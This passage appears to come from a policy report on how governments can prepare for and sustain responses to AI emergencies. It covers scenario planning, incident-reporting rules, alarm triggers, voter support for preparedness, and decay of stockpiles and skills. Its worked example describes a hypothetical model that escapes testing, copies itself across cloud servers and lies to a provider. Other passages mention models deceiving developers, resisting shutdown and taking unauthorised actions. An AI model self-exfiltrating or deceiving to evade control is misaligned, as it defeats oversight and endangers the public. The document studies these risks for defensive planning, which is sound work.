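Defence and homeland-security planners already work this way. They ask what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises, and give priority to whatever would help in most of them. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the method to AI in four steps:

1. **Choose varied scenarios.** The team took four types of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type it chose three either-or axes and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. The axes for loss of control are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself.
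2. **List capabilities.** Each one is a function applied to a target. "Contain × compute", for example, means that a government can cut off the chips a dangerous system runs on. The list has 65 of these.
3. **Rate each capability against each scenario.** Raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and give two scores from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** The rule reflects what the government wants, such as help in as many futures as possible or protection against the worst.

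The axes are meant to stop planners from choosing the scenarios they already have in mind. The US government once used 15 national planning scenarios to decide which capabilities it needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list. Choosing axes also introduces bias, but critics can at least see the choice and argue with it.

The method doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely a scenario is. This is useful for AI because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those below a minimum likelihood. An unprecedented AI emergency could easily be excluded on both grounds.

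### One capability rated against one crisis

The model on rented servers is an example, with an invented timetable. The copy starts running at midnight. The developer notices at 6 a.m. and calls the government, and the cloud provider identifies the account at 8 a.m. Unless someone stops it, the model will have copied itself to two other providers by 8 p.m. The relevant capability is "contain × compute", which here means an official order to cut off the servers.

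Raters first decide when the government would use the capability. They look for the earliest moment when the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action can reach its target. If the need arises at midnight, but officials don't learn of it until 6 a.m. and cannot name the right account until 8 a.m., raters judge the order as if officials gave it at 8 a.m.

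| Criterion | Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the crisis create a need for it? | Yes | The model is outside anyone's control |
| Effectiveness | How much does it change the outcome? | 3 (major) | Every copy is still with one provider |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | No | The provider could close the account itself |
| Externalities | How much harm does the action do? | 1 (low) | Only one account loses its servers |
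| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | Settling the legal authority would probably take longer than the time left |

For the last question, raters use the latest moment before the action becomes less effective or more harmful, which is just before 8 p.m. If the answer is "no," the government has to prepare the capability in advance.

The decision rules then use the other ratings.

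| Rule | Condition for counting the scenario | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Counts |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Counts |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Counts |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Does not count |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, existential scenario | Does not count |

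A capability's result under each rule is the share of scenarios that count. This example assumes that the cloud provider would agree to close the account. If it refused, the order would become necessary and the scenario would count under the load-bearing rule too. The team asks raters to write down such assumptions and to give their reasons before their scores, so that others can see where they disagree.

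### What the pilot found

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The team rated each one itself, at most twice, instead of using a panel of outside experts. Rating all 65 against the 28 scenarios would take 1,820 ratings, even with one rater per pairing. Mengesha and colleagues present the results mainly as a demonstration and describe the ranking as tentative.

Coordination seems to help a little in nearly every crisis but rarely ends one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, or about one. Containing AI systems already in use counted in 32%, or about nine, the highest share under that rule.

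The team concludes that a government could start on coordination before it has agreed how much risk to accept. It could choose a lead institution for each type of crisis and check its contacts with developers and allies, both of which take few resources. This advice is sensible, but coordination ranks high partly because the team gives every scenario equal weight, which favours measures that apply to many scenarios. A government that worked only on coordination could convene the right people quickly and still have no way to contain a model.

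The results for loss of control are more worrying. In one scenario, 12 of the 13 capabilities were at least partly effective and had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could defeat the response, and a government that funded only half of them might gain very little. Even if each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would all work at the same time only 28% of the time.

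Twelve was the highest number for any scenario, though, and biological scenarios needed far fewer. The raters also had to guess whether substitutes exist for actions that no government has tried, and the example above shows how easily that rating can change.

Loss of control was also the hardest crisis to improvise a response to. In 62% of its pairings, the crisis required a capability that a competent government could not put together in time, compared with 38% for biological crises and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could handle more of the response.

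These results suggest that governments could build coordination for general use and add a few specialised tools for the worst cases. In the pilot, existential scenarios required only four capabilities that global catastrophes did not: containment of compute, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. That list is short enough for governments to fund all four, although a different team of raters might produce a different list.

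### When nobody knows who did it

Even with the right capabilities, officials have to choose which to use, and their choice may depend on who caused the crisis. In RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents, which Smith and colleagues ran four times from spring 2025, players first faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players did not learn until the second half, set a week later, that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control.

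Players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- **China.** They would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** They would build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **A rogue AI agent.** They would work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

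The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about which response is needed in the first week could make the right one much harder a week later.

Players also looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to set up a private channel to China about rogue AI before any crisis.

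The exercise is weak evidence about what real officials would do. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The scenario deliberately hid the culprit, so naturally the players wanted to know who it was. They also preferred incompatible responses, which is more informative because better coordination would not solve that problem.

The capabilities that players ask for also depend on the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports a different list from another RAND exercise, including better biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals exploiting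 a fictional government-backed model, which raises the further question of whether a government would restrict a model it had supported. An agency that ran only one of these exercises and bought what the players wanted would risk repeating the influenza mistake.

### What developers have to report

Officials can't respond to an incident until they know about it. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes requiring developers to notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the model and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness.

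Unusually, he defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", whether or not the event has done any harm. The developer would write this case before releasing an advanced model, as a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help someone without security expertise find and exploit software flaws.

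This definition would catch near-misses, as similar rules do in aviation and nuclear power. But the developer writes the claims, so if the case is vague, fewer events would probably count as incidents. The proposal also covers only publicly available models. The model on rented servers escaped during a pre-release test, so its developer would not have to report it. Ortega notes, though, that developers could also write such cases for internal use. The 24 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident, which has sometimes taken weeks in real incidents.

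Existing rules set similar deadlines for some incidents: 24 hours in California, two days under the EU's code of practice and 72 hours in New York. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's applies from January 2027. The EU's code covers only companies that sign it.

How the laws define a reportable incident may matter more than the deadlines. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that California's law and the EU's AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. On their reading of the California law, the loss of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The one clear exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The model on rented servers gave a false name to the cloud provider, not to its developer. Unless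 it had also deceived the developer, California's officials might not hear about the incident until someone was hurt.

Other incidents go unreported because the law considers each one separately. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. A single image might not count as severe, but millions together would. Reporting thresholds can also be too high. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach affecting 10,000 people could cause documented psychological harm without reaching California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. European rules for banks use lower and more varied thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

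The team designed eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event trigger that response immediately, even without confirmed harm: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, its weights leave the developer's systems, or the developer loses control of it. Related incidents count together. When the team applied the criteria to ten incidents, five warranted an international response, two warranted a warning, and three warranted neither.

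That test was lenient because the team judged its own criteria. The team escalated both the Grok images and a case of psychological harm, although neither reached "severe" in any single category on its numerical scales, so the results depended partly on judgement. The test also used only known incidents and alleged plots, so it can show which of these the criteria miss, but not how often they would raise an alarm over ordinary events.

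### False alarms and missed alarms

A sensitive trigger catches more real emergencies but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a government receives 1,010 unusual reports a year, 10 of which mark the start of a real emergency. Responding to a false alarm costs $1 million, and missing a real emergency costs $50 million. The sensitive trigger goes off for nine of the real emergencies and 20% of the harmless reports, compared with five and 1% for a strict trigger.

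| Trigger | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Yearly cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 200 | 1 | $250 million |
| Strict | 10 | 5 | $260 million |
| Sensitive, followed by a quick check | 10 | 2 | $131 million |

The first two cost almost the same. The sensitive trigger causes 190 more false alarms but avoids four misses, so it is the better choice if a miss costs more than about 48 times as much as a false alarm. Missing a catastrophe that does billions of dollars in damage clearly would.

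But the table leaves out how false alarms affect staff. Only 9 of the 209 alarms from the sensitive trigger are real, so staff may stop taking alarms seriously. If they ignored half of all alarms, they would miss five or six of the ten emergencies and do no better than with the strict trigger.

The third option avoids much of this problem. A small team first checks each alarm, at a cost of $100,000 per check, before anyone calls out the full response. In the example, the check dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also one real emergency. The total cost is $131 million, including about $21 million for the checks. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real false-alarm rates for AI emergencies. Still, a cheap first step is likely to be worthwhile whenever the full response is expensive. The same reasoning supports setting a lower legal standard for demanding records than for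 ordering a shutdown.

Warning levels can serve a similar purpose. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, one sign of level four is a single case with three or more indicators, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised use of resources. Waiting for three indicators would prevent many false alarms, but it would delay the response if they appeared one at a time.

Delay is the main weakness of the quick check too. If checking took so long that half of the eight emergencies it confirmed could no longer be contained, the yearly cost in the example would rise to $331 million, more than with either simple trigger. The fastest emergencies therefore need a trigger that skips the check.

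Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate triggers on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. That rule works because a laboratory can confirm smallpox and there should be no cases. "Loss of control" is much harder to confirm, and officials could spend hours arguing about whether it had happened. An unauthorized transfer of model weights out of a developer's network is more like smallpox, since engineers can check their logs for it and it should never happen in normal work.

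## Whether such plans survive without public demand

A well-chosen trigger is useless if the government has already disbanded the team it was meant to activate. Legislators have to renew most budgets every year, and an emergency team may go a decade or more without an emergency to justify its funding.

### The chance of lasting until the crisis

Whether a plan lasts until a crisis depends on the yearly rate at which crises arrive (q) and the yearly rate at which governments cancel programmes like this one (d). If both rates are constant, the chance that a crisis comes before cancellation is q/(q + d), which is the crisis rate's share of the combined rate. The rates in the table are illustrative.

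| Crisis rate | Cancellation rate 20% | Cancellation rate 10% | Cancellation rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% a year | 60% | 75% | 86% |

With a 5% crisis rate, halving the cancellation rate from 20% to 10% raises the chance that the programme still exists when a crisis comes from 20% to 33%, which is worth as much as making the team two-thirds more effective. With a 30% crisis rate, the same change is worth only as much as making the team 25% more effective. Someone who expects an AI emergency within three or four years should therefore worry less about whether a team will survive and more about how effective it is.

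Real cancellation rates vary, because a recession makes cancellation more likely and a frightening incident might bring a programme new money. The formula also treats a programme as either running or cancelled, although many keep their name while losing most of their staff.

### What voters reward

Politicians are probably more likely to cancel a programme if they gain nothing from keeping it. The best-known evidence that they gain nothing is from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). *Myopic Voters* studied how American voters responded to federal spending on natural disasters, using records of spending, disaster damage and votes for the 3,141 US counties (except in Alaska, which doesn't report results by county) over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It counted spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, as relief,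 and spending beforehand, such as flood control and training for firefighters, as preparedness.

Their basic model explains the share of a county's vote that went to the president's party:

vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, and the year effect removes national conditions such as the economy. Relief and preparedness are each the logarithm of one plus the dollars spent per person in the three years before the election.

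When their model also included earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient for relief was 0.454. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. The coefficient for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The federal government accordingly spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded even especially large preparedness projects, so voters' failure to notice such small sums may not fully explain why they didn't respond.

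They estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. The $15 figure assumes a 4% interest rate and a benefit that declines by 6% a year. It is also an average, and the next project funded would probably return less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones.

The $15 figure is a poor guide to the value of an AI response team. Healy and Malhotra tested preparedness for response, including training and contingency planning, separately and found no detectable effect on damage. The savings seem to have come from measures such as flood protection, which are closer to prevention or general resilience. But their data covered damage to property and crops, so it would not show lives saved by a better-trained crew.

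They also found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief paid directly to individuals, but not for relief that benefited everyone, such as money for clearing debris. Removing copies of a model from rented servers is more like clearing debris than compensating a farmer, so a government might win few votes even for an excellent response.

### Later studies

Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found similar results among French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered a mayor's chance of winning. Prevention plans limited the harm to the town's budget, but voters did not reward mayors for having them.

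Mexico City is a counterexample. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) compared neighbourhoods there that received a programme for coping with water shortages to similar ones that did not. Support for the party that ran the programme was higher where people had received it, probably because those households relied less on inadequate water sources and so saw the benefit without waiting for a disaster.

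Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) challenge Healy and Malhotra most directly. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they asked Americans what they wanted instead of inferring it from votes, surveying 2,932 adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They count preparedness as part of prevention. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

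They then described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and 1.5 points with more relief spending.

People may be more generous in surveys than when they vote, and the survey samples were not random. The team therefore also looked at state referendums on preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of the eleven (82%) that legislatures put on general election ballots, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. Eleven is a small number, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

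These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because people in the surveys and referendums had just been told about the spending, while voters in an ordinary election may never hear about it. Legislators also seem to misjudge their voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research in which legislators typically thought the public cared more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Short, in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), says officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention.

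That may be good advice for a governor starting a programme, but it gives less reason to expect the programme to survive its fifth budget, when few voters will notice if its funding ends. All of this research is also about weather, water or disease, and people who would pay for a flood barrier may not want to pay for specialists who examine AI models.

### California's mobile hospitals

In 2006, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic, California bought three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each. According to CalMatters (2020), it also stockpiled 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 ventilators and 21,000 patient beds. The purchases were part of Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's $400 million plan to prepare for pandemics and disasters, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader* (2006).

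The state had a recession instead of the pandemic it had feared, and in 2011 the next governor, Jerry Brown, faced a $26 billion deficit. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that the hospitals had cost $18.3 million and that Brown cut the $1.7 million that paid for workers to set them up and for fresh supplies. The cut equaled less than 0.01% of the deficit, and no major catastrophe had required the hospitals by then.

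Assemblywoman Bonnie Lowenthal wrote in a 2011 Los Angeles Times opinion piece, *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, that legislators from both parties had agreed to cut the hospitals' funding. She asked for one more year of upkeep while the state weighed the costs and benefits, and warned that neglected hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster. The state gave most of the supplies to local hospitals, and the masks expired.

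When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals were rationing masks and looking for ventilators. Keeping the mobile hospitals ready from 2011 until then would have cost about $15 million, less than the state had paid for them.

The state still got some use out of the investment. ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California* describes how the state divided up the parts of the mobile hospitals during the pandemic. Struggling hospitals received three to six tents each, which at times nearly doubled the space in their emergency departments. Keeping the mobile hospitals would not have transformed the response, because their 600 beds were less than 1% of the 73,000 acute-care beds that Lowenthal counted in the state. The missing masks and ventilators probably mattered more.

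California's voters had supported preparedness in 2006, when they approved Proposition 1E, a bond measure for disaster preparedness and flood prevention, with 64.3% of the vote, but they were not asked about the hospitals in 2011.

### France's mask stockpile

The French government lost its stockpile after critics accused it of preparing too much. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, health minister Roselyne Bachelot ordered 94 million doses of vaccine. The virus proved fairly mild, fewer than one in ten people took the vaccine, and Bachelot faced years of criticism for wasting money.

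France also had about a billion surgical masks around that time. A 2013 policy made employers responsible for protecting their own workers. The government later destroyed most of its old masks without replacing them all. In March 2020, health minister Olivier Véran told parliament that the state had only about 150 million surgical masks left, and no reserve of the masks that filter best.

*To Act or not to Act?* (2020) offers a theoretical explanation for such retreats. In its model, a politician loses office if a disaster strikes, but voters may also punish her for precautions they later judge unnecessary. Bachelot's treatment would have taught her successors about the second risk. It is hard to prove that her treatment caused the decline, though, because officials also believed they could buy masks quickly from abroad.

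An AI response team could meet the same reaction after a false alarm. If officials suspended a model across several industries and investigators then found it was harmless, the next minister might decide it was safer to have no team than to risk being blamed for another mistake.

### A programme that lasted

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects Americans' deposits when a bank fails, has existed since 1933. Like an AI response team, it keeps specialists ready for events that may not happen for years. Congress established it by statute, and insured banks fund it through premiums, so it doesn't need annual funding from Congress. It also supervises banks between crises. Millions of depositors know that it protects them and would probably complain if a politician tried to close it.

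Even so, the FDIC's readiness declined. No insured bank failed between mid-2004 and early 2007. By then the agency had cut its staff heavily, and for about ten years most banks had paid no premiums because the insurance fund was full. When banks began to fail in 2008, it had to bring back retired employees. The statute and premiums kept the agency in existence, which made rebuilding much easier, but did not keep it at full strength.

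Voters wanted the FDIC from the start because thousands of banks had failed before Congress created it. An AI response team would lack this important advantage, since it would have to last without public memory of a similar crisis.

### Remembering the failures

California's and France's decisions are well known because a pandemic followed. If COVID-19 had come twenty years later, few people would remember them, and some would call them sensible savings.

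The survival formula gives a rough estimate of how many cancellations people forget. If 100 emergency programmes had a crisis rate of 5% a year and a cancellation rate of 20% a year, governments would cancel 80 of them before any crisis. In about 29 of those cases, a crisis would follow within nine years, as it did in California. Journalists would investigate those 29, while the other 51 governments would have saved years of upkeep without any obvious harm in that time.

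Newspapers also write less about programmes that work. The two stockpiles are therefore evidence of how a government can lose its capacity, but not of how often this happens. A better estimate would come from tracking every emergency programme from its start, including the uneventful ones. Healy and Malhotra's data are less skewed towards failures because they cover nearly every county, whether or not its preparations failed.

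### Private reservists

A private team can operate without voters' support if it has donors. A 2022 proposal for a private emergency response team called for 30 to 50 reservists who could respond to an emergency at two days' notice, with exercises of one or two weeks each year. According to the proposal, a full-time team probably could not last without an emergency, because the most capable people would give up too much by being "benched". Reservists could keep their ordinary work.

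Sentinel, a nonprofit that forecasts global catastrophes, tried something similar. It began recruiting reservists in 2024 and had ten by August. Sentinel's *Emergency response team* describes its ideal recruits as "capable strays", meaning able people without a traditional job who could drop their other projects in an emergency. Between emergencies, they would join occasional exercises.

By November 2025 Sentinel was describing its "reserve team" as something from the past. It still liked the idea of having people who had agreed to help in an emergency, but called its own approach "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". It had raised about $700,000 towards a $1.6 million budget, none of it for emergency response, and had given that work less attention that year for lack of money. An undated page on Sentinel's site lists nine members of a "somewhat inactive emergency response team".

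Its forecasting did much better. Five part-time forecasters, who cost about $85,000 a year, helped produce a weekly briefing on global risks, which gave readers a reason to pay attention and donors something to judge. The reservists produced nothing comparable, so they were presumably easier to neglect.

The reserve format let skilled people keep earning elsewhere while on standby, but somebody still had to organise exercises and keep in touch with them. Sentinel's new plan includes $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $130,000 for an alert system that records volunteers' skills, $100,000 for a fund it could spend within a day, and $45,000 for three drills. The total of $425,000 is five times what it was spending on forecasters.

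Sentinel is one small organisation, and a better-funded reserve might have stayed active. A government could also pay its reservists and protect their jobs. But it would have the same difficulty justifying a reserve that had never been called up, especially compared with an office that produced something every week.

### AI institutions since 2023

The US government's AI testing centre has survived a change of president, though its name and purpose changed. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without an act of Congress. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for it. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and that June his commerce secretary dropped "safety" from the institute's name, making it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed CAISSI in 2026.

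The centre probably survived because it was useful to both administrations. It tests models and works with developers, and it helped to write the October 2026 incident practices. Those tasks could serve a president worried about safety or about foreign competitors. But the centre has stayed small. $10 million is about an eighth of the yearly budget that Fist and colleagues recommend, and a centre of that size can survive for years without being able to manage an emergency.

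Other American plans have even less protection. The new AI reserve has neither a statute nor money from Congress, so the next president could abandon it without anyone's approval. The National Strategic Computing Reserve has not clearly progressed beyond a pilot office.

Companies can also abandon their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

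The pledge resembled a dormant power, but the company that would have had to carry it out could also cancel it, and competition gave the company more to lose by complying. A government that relies on such a pledge in its emergency plan should expect to lose it when several developers are closely matched. A legal duty on all of them would be harder to abandon, because no developer would lose ground to its rivals by obeying.

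### Whether public concern has produced laws or budgets

Public concern about AI is high, judging by the poll that the Cato Institute cited on whether advanced AI will destroy humanity.

That concern has coincided with some new laws, such as the reporting laws in California and New York, but with little money for response. The reserve of experts, for example, is unfunded. The national accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

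One reason may be that the poll measured fear, and people who fear AI can support very different policies. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity may want governments to stop its development and see little point in a response team. Another person may be afraid but unwilling to pay higher taxes. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues are more useful because their questions included taxes and cuts to other programmes. In a similar survey about AI, researchers could ask people whether they would give up $100 million of other spending for a response team, and whether they would rather spend it on prevention.

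Public concern may also fade. A programme that depends on it should get its statute and funding while legislators are still paying attention, provided they have time to write sensible limits.

### Four ways to protect a programme

| Protection | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Ending the programme takes a vote to repeal the law | Legislators can keep the law and cut the money |
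| Multi-year funding | The programme can get through one bad budget | The money eventually runs out |
| Industry fees | The programme doesn't compete with schools and hospitals for tax money | Companies may lobby to lower the fee in quiet years |
| Everyday use | People notice if the programme disappears | Routine work can crowd out emergency practice |

Statutes work best for preserving powers that are seldom used, as shown by the emergency powers in Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, which have long gone unused. A statute would have done less to preserve California's mobile hospitals unless it had also required the state to pay for their upkeep.

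Multi-year funding would have helped more. The hospitals were only five years old when they lost their funding, and a prepaid ten-year maintenance contract might have kept them maintained through the recession. Governments often use bonds for long commitments, as California did for flood prevention. But bonds usually pay for construction, and an AI response team mostly needs money for salaries.

Industry fees suit AI because the companies that create the risk can afford them. If six developers equally shared the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues recommend for the testing centre, each would pay $14 million. Officials may become reluctant to offend the companies that fund them. Congress could reduce that risk by fixing the fee in law and giving developers no say in how the centre spends the money. It should also keep collecting the fee in quiet years, as the FDIC's experience suggests.

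Everyday use is probably the most valuable protection for a team, because it also gives the staff practice. There is already enough work, since developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, an average of more than seven a month. A small permanent unit could examine those cases, help the affected organisations and publish what it learned. Most cases would be far too minor for a full emergency response, but legislators would have some results to consider when they decided on the budget.

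The unit would still need time for larger exercises. If it spent every week on small cases, it could keep its budget but be poorly prepared for an emergency involving several developers at once. Setting aside, say, a tenth of its working time would give each employee about five weeks a year for exercises.

None of these protections works well alone, but a government doesn't need all four for every part of a plan. It could put the emergency powers in a statute, fund the permanent unit with a fee, and give the unit ordinary cases to work on. Keeping chips on call requires a multi-year contract, because the retainer has no visible benefit in a year without incidents.

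### Whether an unpopular programme should survive

A democratic objection to all this is that if voters don't want a programme enough to keep it, perhaps it should end. In 2011, California's elected legislators had a $26 billion deficit and other people to help. A fee or a long contract would have protected the hospitals partly by denying legislators the choice to cut them. Capacity that officials build without public consent and then shield from every later budget may not deserve to survive.

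The objection is most serious for coercive powers. A team of testers that is no longer needed wastes some money, but a future government that the legislature never anticipated could abuse an old power to shut down data centres. Private reserves raise a different problem. Sentinel favours "fast, permissionless action" in a crisis, which is harmless when volunteers tell people where to find vaccines, but voters have not authorised them to interfere with someone's computers.

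Supporters of preparation can reply that a cancelled programme is not necessarily unpopular. Californians never voted on the mobile hospitals, and Gilens and colleagues found that most Americans would accept some sacrifices for prevention. Many of the people who would suffer in a later disaster also have no say in this year's budget. These points are reasonable, but they show only that people support preparing for disasters in general, and a minister could use them to defend almost any programme.

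A legislature can consent to a long commitment and still be free to end it, as parliaments do whenever they establish a court or a central bank. An AI statute could fund the permanent unit for six years, require it to report publicly on its work, and then have legislators vote on whether to continue it. Emergency powers could lapse unless the legislature renewed them more often, perhaps every three years. The unit could then survive a recession or an inattentive minister, but it would still have to persuade a majority every six years that it was worth the money.

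## How prepared capacity loses its value over time

A response unit can be renewed every time it comes up for a vote and still be useless when an incident occurs. Its staff may have forgotten their training, half the numbers on its phone list may be wrong, and its tests may be too easy for the latest models. The readiness half-life is the time in which unmaintained capacity loses half its usefulness. It is only a modelling device, and nobody has measured it for an AI response team, but rough rates of decline are available for some components of that capacity.

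### Equipment

The US Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of medicines and medical supplies, had about 10,000 ventilators ready in April 2020. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that it had another 2,109 it could not use, about one in six of the total. The Hill's *FEMA tells House panel national supply of ventilators running low* gives a similar official count of 9,500 working ventilators.

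The cause was a lapse in maintenance. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, one company's contract to maintain some of the ventilators expired at the end of August 2019, and a contracting dispute kept the next company from starting work until late January, just as the pandemic was beginning. Some of the 2,109 machines may still have worked, but a hospital can hardly connect a patient to a ventilator that nobody has checked.

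Masks age differently and may still work after they expire. An N95 mask typically has a five-year shelf life, after which it loses its official approval whatever its condition. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, tested nearly 4,000 respirators from ten stockpiles, almost all of them N95s made between 2003 and 2013. It ran the tests in 2018 and 2019 (AIHA, 2020), when the masks were roughly 5 to 16 years old, and 98% still met the standards for filtration and breathing resistance. NIOSH still warned against a "false sense of confidence" in expired masks, and the tests did not cover how well the masks fit a face. But many of the masks that California let expire could probably still have filtered the air.

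Stockpile managers need to know how each item ages. A mask past its expiry date may need only an official exemption, while a ventilator that hasn't been maintained needs a technician. The portable kits that AI responders would carry are more like ventilators, because their software needs security updates and their access codes expire.

Even simple supplies can go missing if nobody checks them. FEDweek's *Pandemic Revealed that Some VA Emergency Supplies Were Expired, Audit Says* describes a 2018 review that found some emergency stores at US veterans' hospitals were not ready to use because drugs had expired or disappeared.

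### Trained people

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from earlier experiments that tested people after training and again after a period without practice. It measured the loss of skill in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. A loss of one standard deviation takes an average performer down to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

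*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis for studies from the same period, but only for skills that involve physical movement, such as operating a machine or inserting a breathing tube. The table gives the results for accuracy, with the number of results behind each figure in brackets.

| Time without practice | Change found by Arthur and colleagues | Change found by Tatel |
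|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The first row for Arthur and colleagues leaves out three results that showed no loss, all from tests within a day of training. Their later figures do not rise steadily with time, partly because different rows cover different tasks. Both analyses have very little data on long gaps, which matter most for a team that may wait years for an emergency.

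Tatel's larger analysis, which added studies published since 1998, gives a clearer rate of skill loss. It predicts that accuracy will have fallen by 0.48 standard deviations after three months, 0.72 after six, 1.18 after a year and 2.12 after two years. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which seems to use nearly the same data, estimates that people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

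These rates may not apply to AI investigators, who read logs and examine models rather than perform physical procedures such as inserting breathing tubes. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses for cognitive tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), which suggests that investigators' skills could fade faster. But 88% of their results came from laboratories, where volunteers learn artificial tasks they have little reason to remember. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace-relevant training, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice. A half-life of about a year is a reasonable guess for practised emergency skills, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

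Reservists would keep their technical skills between call-ups because they use them at work. A safety researcher, for example, may examine models every week. She is more likely to forget how to preserve evidence for a court, or which official has to approve a shutdown. Exercises should therefore concentrate on the tasks that reservists never do for their employers.

### Clearances and contact lists

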